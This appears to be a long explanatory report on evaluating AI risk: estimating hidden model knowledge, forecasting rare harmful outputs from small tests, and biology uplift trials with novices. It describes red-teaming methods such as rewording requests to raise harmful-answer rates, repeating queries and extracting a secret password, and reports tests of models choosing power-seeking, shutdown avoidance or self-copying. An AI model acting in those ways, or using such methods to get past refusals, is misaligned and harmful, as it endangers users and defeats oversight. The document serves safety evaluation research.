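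Some of the totals seem to be poor measures of knowledge. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, has a total six times as high as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is far better at mathematics. This is probably because the stronger models repeat themselves. Gemini 1.5 Flash named the Pythagorean theorem 30,000 times in its 30,000 lists and the prime number theorem 29,989 times. Its total of 100 theorems measures how varied its lists are, and anyone could show that it knows more by asking it about a theorem that isn't on them.

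### A hundred times further than the data

Orlitsky and colleagues proved that such estimates can be trusted up to a t proportional to the logarithm of n, and that no method can do better if it has to work for every possible pattern of frequencies. Each model was asked for 600,000 theorem names, and the natural logarithm of 600,000 is about 13. The proof doesn't fix the constant of proportionality, so 13 is only a rough guide, but a t of 100 is far beyond it, since n would have to be about 10⁴³ for its logarithm to reach 100.

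Their error formula leads to the same conclusion. It divides the mean squared error by the square of the largest possible number of new items, and the guaranteed upper bound on the result is n^(−1/t), ignoring a constant factor. With n = 600,000 answers, this bound is about 0.01 at t = 3 and 0.88 at t = 100. Always guessing half the maximum gives an error of at most 0.25, so at t = 100 the guarantee is worse than a blind guess.

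The independent draws are also fewer than 600,000. A model that has just listed the Pythagorean theorem is unlikely to list it again, so 20 theorems in one reply aren't 20 independent draws. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) treats each group of dependent items, such as the cards in a trading card pack, as one draw. Eriksson shows that the Good–Toulmin series still works for groups of limited size when t is no more than about 1. But counting each reply as one draw leaves the theorem study with 30,000 draws per model, and the logarithm of 30,000 is about 10.

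The estimates could still be right, because theorems might follow an easier pattern than the worst case. Li and colleagues checked this by hiding some of the data and predicting it. Their predictions closely matched the hidden counts, but they never hid more than three quarters of the replies, so they tested t only up to 3. They could have tested t = 99 directly by using 300 replies to predict the other 29,700.

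They chose t = 100 because the estimates levelled off at around t = 80, but the formula levels off for any data, even if a model knows infinitely many rare theorems. As t grows with k fixed at 8, the weights approach binomial coefficients with alternating signs, which are 8 for items seen once, −28 for items seen twice, and so on.

The weights also make the estimate very sensitive to chance. At t = 100 and k = 8, each theorem that appeared four times lowers the estimate by 65, and each one that appeared five times raises it by 52. If a single theorem had appeared five times instead of four, the estimate would have been 117 higher. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-3.5 is 125, so two such changes could reverse the ranking.

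Some of the estimates contradict each other. Li and colleagues also estimated how many mathematical items of any kind each model knows, including theorems, lemmas, laws and formulas. This total can't be smaller than the number of theorems, yet the estimates for Gemini 1.5 Flash are 515 theorems and 478 items of all kinds, and for DeepSeek-V3 they are 241 and 203. Similarly, Mistral 7B is estimated to know 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases altogether.

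In the biomedical questions, the ratio varies more with k than with the model. If every keyword had appeared exactly once, the formula would give 10% for k = 10, 12% for k = 8 and 15% for k = 6 for any model. Eight of the nine reported ratios match these values. The ninth, for Llama 3 70B, is 14% instead of 12%.

Extrapolating further than the logarithm of n requires an assumption about how common the rarest items are. Eriksson follows earlier statisticians in assuming a power law, under which new items keep appearing at a steadily falling rate. The number of new items is then S((1 + t)^α − 1), where S is the number seen so far and α is the share of them that appeared only once. For Shakespeare α is 0.46. At t = 1 the formula gives about 11,700 new words, close to the 11,460 from the older method. At t = 100 it gives about 227,000. Both that figure and Efron and Thisted's minimum of 35,000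 fit the plays, and we can't determine from the plays which is closer to the truth.

### Answers that a model recognises but never gives

Counting species can only reveal knowledge that a model sometimes states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model holds but almost never states. They put about 1,700 questions to three open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each question asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, they collected the model's most likely answer and 1,000 randomly sampled answers from the model. The true answer was missing for 64% of questions, so they added it to those sets.

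They defined knowledge as the ability to rank answers. For every pair of one right and one wrong answer to a question, they checked whether a scoring method put the right one higher. External methods scored an answer using only the model's outputs, such as how likely it was to give that answer, or to reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal method was a probe, a simple classifier that they trained to judge whether an answer was right from the model's internal activity while processing it.

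The probe ranked more pairs correctly than any external method for every model and every type of question. The gap averaged 40% of the best external score, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. It never answered "Volvo Buses", which the probe ranked first.

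This matters for the theorem estimates because such answers are neither in the catch nor among the near misses from which the formula extrapolates. It also limits how much a tester gains by asking again. The models' most likely answers were right 21% of the time, and letting the probe choose among all the sampled answers raised this to 24%. The probe would have reached 32% if the true answer had always been among the candidates.

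A sceptic could reply that recognising an answer is easier than knowing it, just as most people can pick a capital city from a list more easily than they can recall it. The probe also needs someone to supply the right answer, so it is little use to an attacker who doesn't have it. The important question for safety is whether some easier method can elicit these facts.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that models often store facts they can't reliably recall. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that preceded it in the original article. It counted as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model might be asked where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played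 its first gig at that club.

The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% with reasoning. These failure rates slightly overstate the problem, because a model that can answer in only one direction counts as failing. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they had not stored.

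The recall failures were concentrated in obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read articles and 99.5% of those from the most-read. But of the facts it had stored, it could recall only 63% of the obscure ones without reasoning, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that looks hidden may instead depend on context, so the right prompt would bring it out.

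If that is right, a tester learns more by changing the context than by repeating the question. A model may fail to recall a fact when asked a bare question but recall it when given the opening paragraphs of a technical paper, which a user who has the paper can paste in. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that no prompt has revealed. Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP-Bio have the opposite bias, because they require only recognition and so may count facts that the model would rarely produce on its own. All these findings concern ordinary facts, mostly ones with a Wikipedia page. They may not apply to the most dangerous material, which a developer may have removed from the training data.

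### From theorem names to dangerous knowledge

Li and colleagues did not test dangerous knowledge, and several features of their method would make it hard to do so. One is that the estimate depends on the prompt. Clearer instructions and longer lists raised the estimated total as well as the number of theorems seen, which could not happen if the total measured everything the model knew. The total measures at most what the model would produce if given the same prompt endlessly. A model that refused every request would list nothing, and the formula would give an estimate of zero, whatever the model knew. Testers could use a version without refusal training, but they would still have to guess which prompts an attacker would try.

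Checking the answers is another difficulty. The study's sources list 2,558 theorems, so a tester could ask about each one instead of estimating. Estimates would be most useful where no such list exists, as with ways to get round a safety measure. But experts would then have to judge every answer and decide which ones describe the same method. If they mistook one method for two, they could count an item seen twice as two items seen once. At Li and colleagues' settings, one such mistake would add about 42 to the estimated number of unseen items.

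Even a correct count of the items a model can name wouldn't measure what it understands or can do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it, and someone who can list a hundred laboratory techniques may be unable to perform any of them. The count also gives every item the same weight, though one could matter more than a thousand others. If a model can explain 19 of the 20 steps in a dangerous procedure, its help may be useless to a novice who can't work out the missing one. A tester who estimates that one item remains unseen still can't tell whether it is that step.

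The older, more modest version of the method is more useful. Eriksson distinguishes how much there is to discover from how much a further search of a given length will discover. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives the example of asking a model a single question 15 times. If 21 possible answers remain unseen and each has a 1% chance of coming up, five more tries should reveal about one of them. A tester deciding whether to make those five tries needs to estimate how many new answers they will reveal, which is much easier than estimating how many remain unseen.

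Suppose that in 1,000 attempts to get past a model's refusals, testers find 32 methods that work. Of these, 20 worked once, 8 twice and 4 three times. The series predicts 20 − 8 + 4 = 16 new methods from another 1,000 attempts, so stopping now would be premature. If every method had turned up many times, the testers could expect few new ones from more attempts of the same kind. Both forecasts apply only to attempts like those already made, so they don't cover what an attacker with a different approach might find.

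## Predicting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

When a test turns up no harmful answers, unseen-species formulas predict that further queries will produce none either. But tests use thousands of examples, while deployed models may process billions of queries a day, according to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*.

A test in which the behaviour never appears still limits how common it can be. If each query independently has a chance p of producing the behaviour, the probability that none of n queries produces it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n queries without the behaviour, testers can therefore be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 queries, the limit is 3 in 10,000.

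If the true rate of a behaviour is one in a million, a test of 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing it. Ten million queries from users would produce it about ten times on average, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance that it never appears. The test's upper limit on the rate, 3 in 10,000, would allow 3,000 harmful answers in those ten million queries. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million queries without a failure.

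In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed getting more information from a small test by measuring how close each query came to producing the behaviour.

### From yes or no to a probability

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for.

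Testing a model on one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour that appears over many answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, and 74% harmfully at least once when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automated judge classified answers as harmful or harmless, and even a very low error rate could inflate the 10,000-answer figures. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, the figure would be about 63% even for a model that never answered harmfully.

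Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from the elicitation probabilities. The worst-query risk is the highest one among all the queries a deployed model receives. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries above some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour if users send each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The queries most likely to produce the behaviour often account for most of the aggregate risk. If one query in 100,000 has a 1% chance of producing it and the rest have a one-in-a-billion chance each, the rest add only about 0.01% between them. But if all 100,000 have a one-in-100,000 chance, the aggregate risk is 63%, although no single query is dangerous. Jones and colleagues therefore calculated the aggregate risk from measured probabilities for ordinary queries and forecasts for queries too rare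 to appear in the test.

### Extending the line

Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory to forecast the worst of 100,000 queries from a test of 1,000. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the size of floods that no one has yet recorded. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel type, in which the probability of extreme values falls exponentially as the values increase.

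They first converted each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p but has no upper limit. If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, the assumption is that for high scores

log S = aψ + b

where a is negative. They took the ten highest scores in the test and fitted a straight line to them. The highest of m scores counts as a one-in-m score, the second highest as a two-in-m score, and so on (strictly, the divisor is m + 1). For a deployment of n queries, they set S to 1/n, which gives a score of −(log n + b)/a, and converted this back into a probability.

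Every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the worst query's log p by the same fraction. Suppose the line puts the worst query in 100 at 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 at 10⁻⁶, so that the fraction is three quarters. The worst query in 10,000 should then be at about 10^(−4.5), the worst in 100,000 at about 1 in 2,400 and the worst in a million at about 1 in 340. A tester who looked at one answer per query would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

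Jones and colleagues justified the Gumbel assumption partly by analogy with training. The logarithm of a model's average error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used to train it, and drawing more queries and keeping the worst is a little like training more. The analogy is only suggestive, so the case for the method depends on how well it forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

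The first experiments used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Jones and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be helpful without refusing, then had it write 100,000 queries for each question, meant to draw out the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet had safety training. Measuring tiny probabilities by repeated sampling would have taken too many samples, so they mostly calculated the probability of one fixed sentence that gave the answer, or of a key word in it.

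Further experiments used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular job. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In both sets of experiments, the test used 100 to 1,000 queries or prompts, and most forecasts were for 10,000 to 90,000 of them. The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

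| Average error, in orders of magnitude | Top-ten line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts for harmful information were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Anthropic reports a higher figure, 86% within a factor of ten, for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the line underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

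The choice of error measure matters when probabilities are this small. The average errors in the first row are all below 0.02 when measured in plain probability, but a forecast of zero could score just as well. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule designed for estimates of rare events, such as those with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

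For the misaligned choices, the average error in plain probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. But a developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the test made the model favour the misaligned option, and in those cases the average error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to groups of ten questions, the bell curve did slightly better on this measure.

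The most realistic experiment measured how often Claude 3.5 Haiku's sampled answers contained the key word, using up to 10,000 queries. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which a deployed query worked more than half the time but no test query did. It is a useful warning system, though an answer can contain the key word without being useful to an attacker.

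### Where the line breaks

None of these forecasts went beyond three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues argue that this needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but a small error in the slope matters more the further the line is extended. In the example above, the line predicts that the first query with a 1% chance of success will appear after about 7 million queries. If the exponent shrank to 80% of its size at each step instead of 75%, that query would appear after about 84 million.

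Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the errors come partly from chance. The fit treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but on a logarithmic scale it is on average rarer than that. The line therefore tends to rise too fast and the forecast tends to be too high, which is consistent with the 34% rate of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found. An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, called overprediction typical.

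The tail may also be curved. A straight line overshoots if the scores approach a ceiling and undershoots if they rise faster and faster. Even a normal distribution, whose highest values follow the Gumbel type in the limit, has a tail that keeps bending, so a line that fits a short stretch can be wrong further out.

The most dangerous error comes from a kind of query that the test lacks. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works well on the model. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while a million queries from users would contain about 100. The line then describes only the other queries. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if the scores of common queries carry little information about the scores of rare ones, no method can forecast successfully from the common ones alone.

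They tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the worst prompt scored higher than forecast, by a factor of 5 to 246 at the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate. These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, and the ten highest of 44 scores hardly represent the extremes. Larger tests didn't reliably fix the error. With a similar score for one of the models, the average forecast was too low from 1,000 prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and far too high from 25,000. Because the error can change direction with the number of test prompts, a developer can't correct for it by adding a standard margin.

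All of this assumes that test queries and users' queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately broke this assumption in a game where a model has to keep a password secret. When they fitted the line to the mildest attempts to extract the password and used it to forecast the other attempts, the typical error rose from 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. They also proved that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount far enough out in the tail.

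Attackers break the assumption that queries are drawn at random, because they can try several wordings and keep the best. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to get round the refusals. The rewording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request about xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5 7B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from 1 in 5,000 to 45% with the most effective rewording.

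The formula for aggregate risk assumes that users send each query once, but attackers can repeat them. An attacker who finds a query that works 1 time in 2,400 can send it 10,000 times and have a 98% chance of at least one success. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, and they left changes in the queries to later work.

### Measuring smaller probabilities

Angell and colleagues addressed another weakness, the use of one fixed sentence to represent all harmful answers. They altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then sampled from the altered model. To correct for the change, they used importance sampling, which weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful and each was 1,000 times likelier under the altered model, the estimated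 rate for the original is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would usually include no harmful ones.

These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues then used them to predict the worst-query risk on new queries, and the predictions were good. This was an easy test, because the new set was only 2.3 times as large as the old one and the random split could put rewordings of the same request in both. The method also requires the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

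Testers who can't access a model's weights can search for rare behaviour in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated prompts from random numbers, kept those with the most severe results, produced variations on them and repeated the process. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would produce extremely long answers.

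The probabilities hold only for prompts generated in this way, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in actual use. They note that an OpenAI method does simulate realistic conversations but can't measure behaviour that is too rare. Neither method shows how often real users would trigger a very rare failure.

### A forecast for one model

The tail of the distribution depends on the model as well as the queries, so training can change it. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned a small model on many password games to make forecasts more accurate, penalising it whenever the line fitted to a small set of prompts failed to predict the worst result in a larger set. On new passwords, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest chance of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

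A model trained on a score may learn to do well on the score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a larger model by reading 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained one in none. On the toxic prompts, however, their first attempts produced models that answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version avoided this and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

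A line fitted to one model extrapolates from fewer queries to more for that same model. It can't be used to predict the behaviour of that model's successor, because training changes the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum also found no trend that would allow a correction for model size. Among the Gemma 3 models, the forecast was too low by a factor of 5 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 246 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Forecasting the scores of future models requires a pattern that holds across models.

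The same limit applies to a stolen copy. The probabilities describe a model with its refusal training in place, so they are closer to propensity than to capability, and their tail would be different if a thief removed that training. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers build test sets from past queries and update the forecast after release, when they can check whether the line still fits real queries.

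## From exam questions to laboratory trials: testing for biological risk

A model that gives harmful answers may still give little help to someone who wants to cause harm, because that person has to put the answers into practice. In biology, researchers have studied this step with increasingly realistic tests. In 2024 they mostly asked models multiple-choice questions, and by the summer of 2025 they were comparing novices who worked in a laboratory with and without a model's help.

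WMDP, whose biology questions served earlier as an example of adaptive testing, comes from the first of these stages. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a "proxy" for weapons of mass destruction, meaning that its questions stand in for knowledge too dangerous to publish. It also has about 1,990 questions on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). That paper uses WMDP for its other original purpose, checking whether a training method has removed hazardous knowledge from a model.

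Tests of this kind quickly stopped being useful as a warning sign. Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, recounts that when the UK AI Security Institute put 101 microbiology questions to successive models, accuracy rose from about 5% in 2021 to 60% in 2023. By 2025 the leading models outscored experts on tests of biological knowledge, according to Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. A high score is therefore weak evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

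### Questions that a search engine can't answer

The research group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published a harder test, the Virology Capabilities Test, in April 2025. Each of its 322 questions, many with images, describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the designers left out general methods of molecular and cell biology, along with a small amount of virology they judged too hazardous. Other experts then checked the answers.

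The designers wanted questions that a web search wouldn't answer. They worked with 57 virologists, many of whom drew on obscure practical problems from their own experiments, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Explanations of such problems are often missing from the web because scientists rarely publish why a particular experiment failed. They learn this in the lab or from a colleague.

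*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and it outscored 94% of the experts when the testers compared it with each one on the questions that expert had answered.

The experts' score looks worse than it is. Guessing gives 25% on an ordinary test with four options, but these test-takers had to identify every correct statement in a list of 4 to 10. Someone who guessed true or false for each statement would get the whole list right between 1 time in 16 and 1 time in 1,024, depending on its length. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). A virologist at work can ask a colleague or repeat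 an experiment.

These practicing virologists got nearly four in five questions wrong, so a high score on the test isn't necessary for success in a laboratory, and a model with a low score might still be a useful assistant. A high score isn't sufficient either, because the questions don't test hands-on skill, as Hong and colleagues point out.

### Why beating experts doesn't show that novices gain

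Describing a laboratory problem is part of the difficulty of solving it. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a virologist has already described the problem for the model, choosing the relevant observations and naming them correctly. A novice whose cells have died may not know which of the many things they did that week are worth mentioning.

The novice also has to judge the reply. A model that gets 44% of the questions right gets 56% wrong, and a novice is less likely than an expert to notice which answers make no sense. Even when an answer is correct, the novice still has to do the work by hand, and might have found the same answer in a textbook or a video. The quantity that matters for safety is uplift, the difference between what people achieve with a model and without it, so the only direct way to measure it is to test people.

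Zhang and colleagues measured how much models help novices with computer-based biology tasks. Ten people from backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions from several biology tests, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and programming experience but little experience of complex biological experiments, did longer computing tasks, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models scored higher than the experts.

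This is a large effect, though its exact size is unclear. Zhang and colleagues also describe a gain of about fourfold on one test as the most extreme case, so the overall figure can hardly be a simple average of the gains on each test. More importantly, the models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. To a large extent, the novices were passing on the models' answers and sometimes making them worse. For this reason, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that every uplift study test the model alone, as well as people alone and people with the model.

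On a written test, uplift follows almost automatically from a model's own score, because the novice only has to copy the model's answers. A laboratory task also requires someone to carry out the procedure.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, ran the largest test of this kind between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. All participants first received four hours of training in how to use models. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests.

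The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. Hong and colleagues told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

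The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
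| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells, where the group with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, with 80% succeeding with models and 63% without. That comparison is weaker evidence, because access to models might have affected who kept coming. Hong and colleagues also compared the groups on several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes one significant result less surprising.

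People with models tended to get further even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who got that far was larger in the group with models. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would be, since anyone who reaches a late step also counts at all the earlier ones. But they fit with the idea that models make it easier to start.

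The participants' records suggest why the models didn't help more. For the DNA task, the models often proposed wrong sequences and supplies. People who used the models submitted their first orders sooner but were no quicker to order the right things. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what careful technique looks like. Two fifths of the group with models never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

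Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between these results and the models' test scores. The scores may overstate how useful a model is to a novice, or the participants may not have known how to use the models well. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which counts slightly against the second explanation, but they may not have used them more skilfully. The trial had no group of highly trained users, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

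### What nine completions can show

Nine of the 153 people (6%) completed the central tasks, far fewer than Hong and colleagues had planned for. They had assumed that 19% would do so without models and 40% with them, and had chosen the size of the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study expected 12% and 27%.

With so few completions, the trial could detect only a large effect. Since the internet group had five successes, the other group would have needed at least 13 for the difference to be significant under the test that Hong and colleagues used. If models had doubled the rate of success, we would expect only about ten. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference therefore lowers by only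 about a third the odds that models double a novice's odds of success.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift studies should name the smallest worrying effect and test whether the data rule it out, instead of reporting that they found no significant difference. They give a fivefold increase as an example. The interval for the main outcome ends at 2.62, so the trial is strong evidence against a fivefold increase for these tasks, people and models. A twofold increase remains quite possible. Whether that would be dangerous is a separate question, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how much uplift for novices matters.

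After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more precise estimate. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 times on a further task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that models help at all. This estimate is for a single typical task, not the whole sequence, although its interval happens to have the same upper limit as the one for the main outcome.

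The distinction matters because small gains can compound. If a project had three independent steps and an AI model multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, it would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. The trial showed little sign of this, since the same statistical model estimated the uplift for the three central tasks together at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. But a real attempt would have more steps than the trial. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and let people work on most of the tasks separately.

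The trial's results were also out of date by the time they were published. The trial began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 arrived two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. When Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that the most capable models could do. No laboratory trial with models from 2026 appears to have been published.

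This delay is hard to avoid because a trial takes months and new models appear more often than that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials, and repeating the trial only when the prediction crosses a set limit. The idea is sensible, but there is almost no data to fit the formula. A formula with a separate weight for each benchmark needs more trials than it has benchmarks, and most earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer. The one large trial also found that high benchmark scores had not led to much practical success.

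### Working backward from a convincing experiment

Righetti anticipated much of this in his August 2024 essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence. He imagined the head of an AI company asking whether a new model was dangerous. If the model passes a test of biological knowledge, critics can reply that making anything in biology takes more than facts. If it later learns to troubleshoot experiments, they can say a novice wouldn't know what to ask. And if it helps novices with some laboratory exercises, they can say the exercises were easier than making a weapon.

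Each objection is reasonable and leads to a slightly harder test. Righetti worried that, as soon as 2025 or 2026, models could pass every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. When he wrote, models were well below the level of a doctoral researcher on one test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Eight months later, o3 outscored most of the virologists who took another troubleshooting test.

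He proposed starting with an experiment that would convince nearly everyone, then making whatever compromises were necessary. In this experiment, people without expertise would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, about three months and a space fitted out like a garage laboratory. They would have to find a procedure, buy their own equipment and learn the manual skills. If the group with AI succeeded far more often, he argued, few people could still deny that the model was dangerous.

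Righetti is also a senior author of the 2025 trial, which is closer to this design than any other public study. It randomly assigned participants, who did real laboratory work with almost no guidance. But they didn't have to acquire equipment and materials, and the work was split into separate tasks, so the trial was easier than the experiment he had described. Even so, only 6% of participants finished the central tasks.

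That result shows how expensive the full version could be. At $50,000 each, a trial with 153 people would cost more than $7.6 million in participants' budgets alone. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate would need about 350 people in each group, or $35 million. If only 1% of people succeeded at the harder tasks without a model, it would need about 2,500 in each group. Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing the success rate with a model by the rate without it, but this ratio would also become erratic. If nobody succeeded without a model, one lucky participant with a model would make the ratio infinite, which they would treat as a sign of an entirely new capability.

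Finding a very large effect would take far fewer people. If nobody could do the task alone and a fifth of people could do it with a model, a trial with 40 people in each group would have a better than 90% chance of a significant result. The gold-standard experiment therefore works well for proving that a model is very dangerous but poorly for showing that it adds only a little risk, much like the hard test in the invented example at the start. Researchers first need to decide what size of effect would justify action. Righetti left this open, asking whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough or whether it would take 50%.

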